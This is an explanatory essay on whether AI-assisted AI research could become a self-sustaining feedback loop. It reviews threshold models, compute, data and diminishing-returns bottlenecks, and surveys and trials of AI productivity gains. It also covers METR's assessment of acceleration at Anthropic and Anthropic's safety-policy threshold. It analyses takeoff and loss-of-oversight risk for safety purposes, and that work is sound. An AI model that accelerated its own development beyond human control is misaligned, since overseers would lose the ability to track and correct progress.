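The size of a point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the condition for AI, because a change of scale makes one factor larger and another smaller by the same proportion, so the product stays the same. Chess ratings have a similar scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the usual rating, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

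No study has directly measured how much a point adds in practice, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of 15%.

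At 9%, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. One point gained from outside the loop, for instance by adding chips, eventually leads to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.31, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI would more than double the effect of everything else that developers do, but the process would still depend on them to keep adding people and chips.

### How far could better data move the estimate?

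The fourfold figure is the easiest to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point.

The engineers were also judging their own work, which is only one input to research. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If human work contributes a similar share of research, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. Research productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

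The strongest reason not to take much comfort from the 9% is that it is an average, so the recent rate could be higher. Early gains in capability did very little for researchers, because a model that gets most of its code wrong doesn't save them time. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points added nothing and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain. The recent rate would then be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the true figure has been rising, but their estimate cannot show how steeply.

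The return to research is uncertain because it is based on a threefold yearly rise in efficiency, which comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone. Among estimates that cover all stages of training, one is 3.5-fold and another is tenfold. At tenfold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The 9% figure already exceeds that, so the feedback loop would speed itself up instead of fading, even with no change in what AI does for researchers.

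Newer data on research effort might have the opposite effect. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out, partly because the share was probably still small. If this means that total research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23%. Dividing one growth rate by the other is also valid only while efficiency grows fairly steadily, so the method becomes least reliable when an acceleration begins.

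How much capability improves with efficiency seems better measured, because the relationship between compute and the index has held across a very wide range of model sizes. But the estimate depends on treating better algorithms as interchangeable with more chips, which may be wrong if some algorithms only help in larger training runs.

Even a correct estimate would describe only the present. AI may help greatly with some parts of model training and hardly at all with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that step's compute tenfold lowers the total from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold cut lowers it only to 50.5. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become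 at most twice as fast. During a spurt the product could exceed 1 and then drop back. Narrow capability alone could also drive the loop while broad capability lags.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to build still better models. This loop is already running, and though it is slower than the one through algorithms, it adds to the overall feedback. AI progress as a whole may therefore be closer to sustaining itself than a figure for fixed compute implies.

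Most of this uncertainty is about facts that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. The most useful addition might be a randomised trial that gives some research teams a new model and others the previous one. This would directly measure what a point or two of capability is worth, which now has to be inferred from a survey and a 16-point gap.

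### Crossing the threshold without noticing

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from the mathematics of whether small disturbances grow or die away. Its central quantity, a reproduction number, plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k and also has a threshold of 1. The number is the amount an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, multiplied by the share of that potential that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder.

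People can remain in this loop without weakening it, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. A fully automated laboratory could have a low reproduction number if most of its AI systems' work failed in testing.

Hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress in this model but doesn't change the reproduction number, because the extra resources make both the gains and the hard problems arrive sooner. So very rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop has become self-amplifying. A self-amplifying loop can also go unnoticed, because just above the threshold, extra gains grow too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, an extra gain takes almost two years to double, and more research effort can't shorten that unless the cycle gets shorter.

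Simulations in the same paper show how much feedback can matter below and above the threshold. Without feedback from AI to research, it takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and 96 to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback, which never gets near the threshold, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. The strongest feedback cuts the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and nobody has measured the ones that matter most. But the simulations do suggest that feedback could change how long a takeoff lasts far more than when it starts. The simulated explosions also end by themselves, as research nears the limits of its current methods and the reproduction number drops below 1 again. A new architecture or training method could start another.

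The model also bears on Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about whether AI projects would share their improvements. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each unit of improvement at one leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither could keep the process going alone, but together they produce 1.1 new units for each unit of improvement. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of developers that shared heavily went from human-level AI to superintelligence in under three years, compared with six for secretive laboratories, even though the open group put in less effort. Sharing makes it harder for one project to race ahead of the others, as Hanson argued, but it may also speed them all up.

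Ord doubts that anyone could tell from measurements that an explosion had begun. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the curve, and slow stretches can give way to faster ones, or the reverse. An elasticity above 1 over the range observed so far is limited evidence for an explosion. Close to the threshold, the outcome is extremely sensitive to differences much smaller than the errors in any current measurement.

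Some popular measures would mislead even if they were exact. METR's "time horizon" measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. It has grown at least exponentially for years and could in principle reach infinity. That would only mean that AI never failed at the kinds of computer task in the test. It could still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work, and might be no quicker at building its successor. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Unlike benchmark scores, those figures would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

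## What could hold the feedback loop back?

AI research takes chips, data and, so far, people. If any of these run short, more and better AI researchers will not speed up progress much. Shortages limit how much AI gains each time it goes around the feedback loop, while generation time limits how often it can do so. Companies can buy more chips, but a fast takeoff would probably happen faster than they could build chip factories and power stations. Most of the arguments are therefore about what would happen if AI did more and more research while the number of chips stayed about the same.

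### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 90% of its research and development compute into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

A shortage of experiments matters less if careful thinking can replace them. Economists measure how well one input can make up for a lack of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). They call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose researchers and experimental compute count equally in a laboratory's work, and the laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. Under the standard formula, its research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, its effort less than doubles, no matter how many researchers it adds.

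In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer σ from what AI companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, and barely more if it can't. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

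The first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The second replaced raw compute with the number of experiments as large as the company's newest model, and gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

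The results differ because compute became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. The newest models grew so fast that the cost of testing an idea at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute. They were probably switching to a cheaper input if the relevant price is that of compute itself. But if it is the price of a full-size experiment, they were probably paying more because they couldn't do without such experiments.

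Neither calculation is convincing. If the first was right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed its result, but the result changed completely. It also fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu worked out compute prices another way. The second calculation assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare.

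If σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, an intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The usual reply is that better researchers get more from each experiment. They can design experiments better, skip those that are unlikely to work, and test ideas on small models first. The chips for one full-size experiment can run a thousand experiments on models a thousandth of the size, which helps if the results hold for the full-size model. There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, a single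 improvement in judgement only raises the limit, and AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to escape it.

### Compute for running AI researchers

AIs that do research also need chips to run on. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve as a researcher. It can become more capable, meaning that it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, meaning that it gets more done on those tasks with the same amount of compute.

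Suppose research consists of ten kinds of task, all necessary, and a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI workers. If AI can do five of the tasks, each gets 200 AI workers and people do the rest. If a more capable model can do nine, people can concentrate on the last one, but each of the nine gets only about 111 AI workers. The total is still 1,000, and a workforce that doesn't grow can't sustain the pace of research as ideas get harder to find.

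Efficiency gains alone would not cause an intelligence explosion. If the same chips could run 100,000 AI workers but AI could do only five of the ten kinds of task needed, the other five would limit progress. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly, and the slower of the two limits the overall speed.

Tadepalli gives each a return that must exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates the efficiency return by comparing growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. The result is 1.07, close to the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues found with different data.

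The capability return is 3.45, which looks much safer. It comes from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given the lengths of the tasks in METR's test, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. Tadepalli credits a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs.

In simulations that varied all the inputs across plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

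I expect the capability return to be less secure than it looks, because it depends on 96 test tasks being a fair sample of AI research. Real projects may contain more long tasks, or tasks that are hard for reasons other than length. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could easily be the most important bottleneck. On the other hand, the model could understate how much AI would help if it chose research directions better than any person, because it counts this only as an efficiency gain.

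The rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Among the estimates Tadepalli pools, efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year in one and only 9% a year in another. The 9% estimate counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs.

### Improvements that need larger training runs

Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made the pre-training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the transformer. Multiplying their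 separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Most of the historical gain in efficiency seems to have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch made training 352 times more efficient. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

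The apparent steady stream of inventions may therefore have been a few inventions that helped more each year because companies kept buying compute. For example, many recent models use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each word. A series of ever larger models of this kind appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it stays twice as efficient throughout.

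If computing power stopped growing, much of the apparent progress in efficiency would stop too. Estimates of the feedback loop's strength based on past efficiency gains may therefore be too high. Replacing large experiments with small ones also looks less promising, since an idea that would greatly improve a large training run may look ordinary in a small one.

These are long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and small errors in the measured trend would greatly change the estimates at the scale of 2023. The study also stops before the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

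Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. The research organisation Forethought adds, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, that each increase in scale may make a new set of algorithms worth finding. A laboratory with far more chips than laboratories have today could therefore have many untried ideas to work through, even if it bought no more chips. Past progress at fixed scale would then be a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains.

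### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data. They also judged models by how well they predict text, which may miss much of the benefit of better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because it covers better data as well as better algorithms.

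Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its design and training method are nearly the same as those of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, but it performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data was larger and included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tasks used to test models much more closely than web pages do. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites for models to practise on.

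The need for better data could slow the loop because better algorithms don't automatically provide it. Developers can filter the existing internet only so much. If every new skill needs its own collection of expert examples, AI will improve one skill at a time and at great expense. Millidge thinks that AI built this way is unlikely to become superintelligent suddenly. A shortage of suitable examples could also make broad capability lag behind narrow capability.

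Millidge admitted that the argument came from experience, without detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new types of model on old and new data, using the same compute, to see which change helped more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using publicly available methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

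This result seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who credit most progress to two changes in algorithms. But Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest algorithmic gain. They also used small training runs, where such gains are hardest to see, and scored models on how well they answered questions instead of how well they predicted text.

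Patel and Han doubt that their result applies fully to the largest models. Careful filtering helps small models most because they have little room for useless text, whereas a large model can learn from plenty of mediocre material. Many improvements in model design also made very large training runs possible, a benefit their test could not measure.

Even if data matters most, it may not slow an automated laboratory much. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements in data were the kind AI could find by trial and error, by training small models on different selections of text and keeping what works. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that AI could help design practice tasks for reinforcement learning. I find this persuasive for verifiable tasks, where AI can generate problems and check the answers easily, but less so for skills that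 only experts can judge.

### Easy gains first

Progress could also slow because AI quickly uses up the improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot can strip all the lower branches, but a second robot of the same height has little left to pick.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a version of the piece on a discussion forum, estimates that as of March 2026, agents could improve an algorithm by about as much as a professional would in a month. To get further, they needed a stronger model or better supporting software. Two agents were not as good as two people, even though one agent might be as good as one person.

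METR later found the same pattern in a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR interviewed the volunteers and estimated that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human work. Agents made their first gains cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. This was one run on one program, so other kinds of research might show a different pattern.

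If the pattern is general, a laboratory probably can't speed up research steadily by running more copies of the same AI. In Jones's equation, λ would be very low once the copies had found the easy improvements. But a new generation of AI is like a taller robot in the apple-picking model, and could bring another burst of progress. The limit therefore applies to what one generation can do, and a takeoff could still happen if each generation reached much higher than the last and arrived soon after it.

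### Two sceptical cases

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits in *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects. By early 2026, he accepted that AI had become central to building AI and expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he thought friction would waste more and more of the added effort, so in hindsight progress would look more linear than exponential.

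Lambert's first reason is that AI works best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. The best human researchers, by contrast, make many ideas work together without damaging what the model already does well. Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of later training. He also says that models' writing ability has mostly levelled off because people's preferences conflict.

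Second, adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. AI managers could come up with the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem, because similar models tend to produce similar ideas.

The third is that people will continue to decide who gets expensive compute. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but will make it harder for AI to run whole development projects alone. Politics outside the laboratory may matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

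Later measurements support Lambert most clearly on diminishing returns, since METR's agents stopped making progress on NanoGPT long before they ran out of possible improvements. They give less support to the view that people will keep their advantage in research judgement, given Claude Mythos Preview's results against human researchers. The prediction of roughly linear progress looks doubtful so far, because an outside assessment in November 2026 found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The speedup could still be a temporary burst of easy gains, as Lambert would expect, and it will take several more generations of models to tell.

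The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their headline calculation is that the loop would need to be less than twice as strong.

Two corrections that Cunningham and colleagues suggest could explain much of the gap. If human work counts as only a third of research effort, the loop is about five times too weak. If METR's twofold productivity gain also replaces Anthropic's fourfold one, the loop is about ten times too weak. So Naam's range is reasonable as an estimate of the loop's average strength since early 2025.

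Naam's estimate is a weaker guide to what comes next, because AI has been getting more useful to researchers. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but the November assessment of Anthropic counts against that. Tadepalli's estimate is much closer to the threshold, partly because Naam asks how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually sustain itself if AI kept taking over research tasks and getting cheaper to run at recent rates. The loop could be far too weak today and still become strong enough to sustain itself within a few generations of models.

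## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

Any estimate of the feedback loop's strength has to start from how much today's AI helps the people who build the next models. Three measures of that help are easily confused: how much code engineers produce, how much more they feel they get done, and how much faster AI systems improve. Only the last drives a takeoff, and the other two tend to exaggerate it. For example, an AI agent might take ten minutes to make an interactive chart that would have taken a researcher two days by hand, a speed-up of almost 100-fold, but the research has barely advanced if nobody would have spent two days on the chart.

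### From lines of code to research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

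Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that AI multiplies the code by eight but doesn't help with the rest. Under a standard economic formula that gives the two halves equal weight, each researcher's output would rise by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold.

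Research also needs compute, and making researchers more productive does not supply more of it. If researchers' work has a weight of 55% and compute 45%, as Greenblatt has suggested, the eightfold gain in code multiplies the pace of research by 2.8 to the power of 0.55, or about 1.8.

The 2.8-fold figure hardly changes across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. The half of the work that AI doesn't help with could still delay the rest, but Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code means engineers have shifted towards work that uses more of it. If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, engineers who could write code instantly would finish only twice as many projects, and so would produce only twice as much code.

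The calculation is much more sensitive to how useful the extra code is. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that Anthropic's code might be 1.5 times as wordy as before and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. The same formulas then give a 1.6-fold gain per researcher and only a 1.3-fold gain for research as a whole.

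Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times two quarters later, though AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. But this doesn't answer the objection about value, because when code is easier to produce, people ask for more that they don't really need. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened without AI, so they didn't save anyone four years of research.

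On the other hand, Kwa's calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made that half of the work even 1.3 times as productive, each researcher's gain would rise from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold. Kwa's best guess, after weighing these points, is about 2.5-fold.

### What people feel and what a clock measures

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's first experiment on the subject gives good reason for caution.

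Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the programmers thought AI was making them about 20% faster on average.

That result is now out of date, since AI models and people's skill in using them have both improved a great deal. The gap of about 40 percentage points between AI's perceived and actual effect on the programmers' speed is still useful.

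METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, at least for $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks, and probably many of the people, that AI helped most.

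Surveys avoid this problem but have the first one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was threefold for speed but 1.4-fold to twofold for value, depending on the wording. This is consistent with people using AI partly for tasks that were not worth doing before.

The respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so they could both be right, but the respondents may have overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR's employees, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see public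 work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

A better method is to give everyone AI but vary which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody has to work without AI in such a trial, and it compares two generations of models, which is the comparison needed to estimate the loop's strength. But this was a pilot on a single task with an instant, automatic score. The gain over a whole research project would probably be smaller, because projects also involve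 waiting, arguing and false starts.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than study the researchers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

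Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

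The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single score for each of about 300 models. The statistical method estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. If progress has accelerated, a straight line fitted to the later scores should be steeper than one fitted to the earlier scores.

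METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. The faster rate is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier rate was about 15.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

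METR saw a steeper slope in the graph, but some readers saw a single jump. Anthropic's new Mythos models scored much higher than their predecessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no other change. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, and the line after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. So there was probably an acceleration, but part of the 1.9 may reflect one unusually good family of models.

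### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That share would mean AI has raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7, or about 1.3 using the figure for all developers. Kwa's calculation gave similar results, 1.8 from the raw count of code and 1.3 after Rush's corrections. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one method starts from code and the other from benchmark scores. But both leave open whether AI has made research a third faster or nearly twice as fast.

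There is little public evidence for the 80%. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Otherwise, the estimate depends on interviews, internal data and the team's judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

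One such cause could be reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the industry's best scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started training models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have helped much. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited later from the new training method.

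This rival explanation is serious because it would account for two similar events with one cause. It could also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, because their earlier progress would already include the speed-up. It does not explain everything, since METR saw evidence about AI's contribution that is not public. Both causes may have contributed, with better reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it.

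If reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration, the acceleration may also be narrower than the index implies. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The exception was a set of programming problems on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in training. METR's result likewise covers well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how the result relates to ability in the wider world.

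### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Evidence from OpenAI avoids the problem of reinforcement learning because it concerns pretraining, an earlier stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this loss for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code.

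Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. From 2022 until February 2026, the loss (on the logarithmic scale researchers normally use) fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training runs grow, predict a slowdown instead.

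Seven times is much larger than METR's 1.9, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are getting more capable seven times as fast, because models with similar loss can differ in capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. For the same reason, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out an important part of training, though he values it as a research tool and published his company's curve.

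The bend in OpenAI's curve could also have a fairly ordinary explanation. A LessWrong commenter, in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of mostly human ideas and used chips it could not use well before, so the loss would have fallen quickly even if AI had contributed nothing.

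The next few models will test the backlog theory. A backlog runs out, so if the theory is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If it keeps falling at the new rate for another year or two, stored-up human research will be a much less convincing explanation. For now, the steep part of the curve covers less than a year. It shows that pretraining at one company has sped up sharply, but gives little evidence about why.

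### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Kwa describes as AI doubling the overall pace. In April 2026 the company said it was "well short of" such a doubling. Under Kwa's formulas, a doubling would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive, and AI would probably have to do more than 90% of the coding. A company could therefore automate nearly all of its programming before reaching the threshold.

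METR has twice found Anthropic's reasoning about this kind of risk too weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. It objected to a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and noted that research could speed up a great deal long before AI could do all of it.

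The second criticism came with the eleven-week assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it concluded that the company's August report had understated the acceleration, and that those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed by the time of the assessment.

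On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of research. It still matters because Anthropic can see the evidence that it removed from METR's assessment.

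### Has the loop begun to sustain itself?

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. If AI made research twice as fast and then gave no further help, scores would follow a steeper straight line from then on, much like the one METR drew. A self-sustaining acceleration should make the line keep bending upwards. We cannot tell the two apart from one bend measured over about a year.

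The growing supply of chips makes the test harder. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Kwa estimates that compute still triples every year, which by itself raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year.

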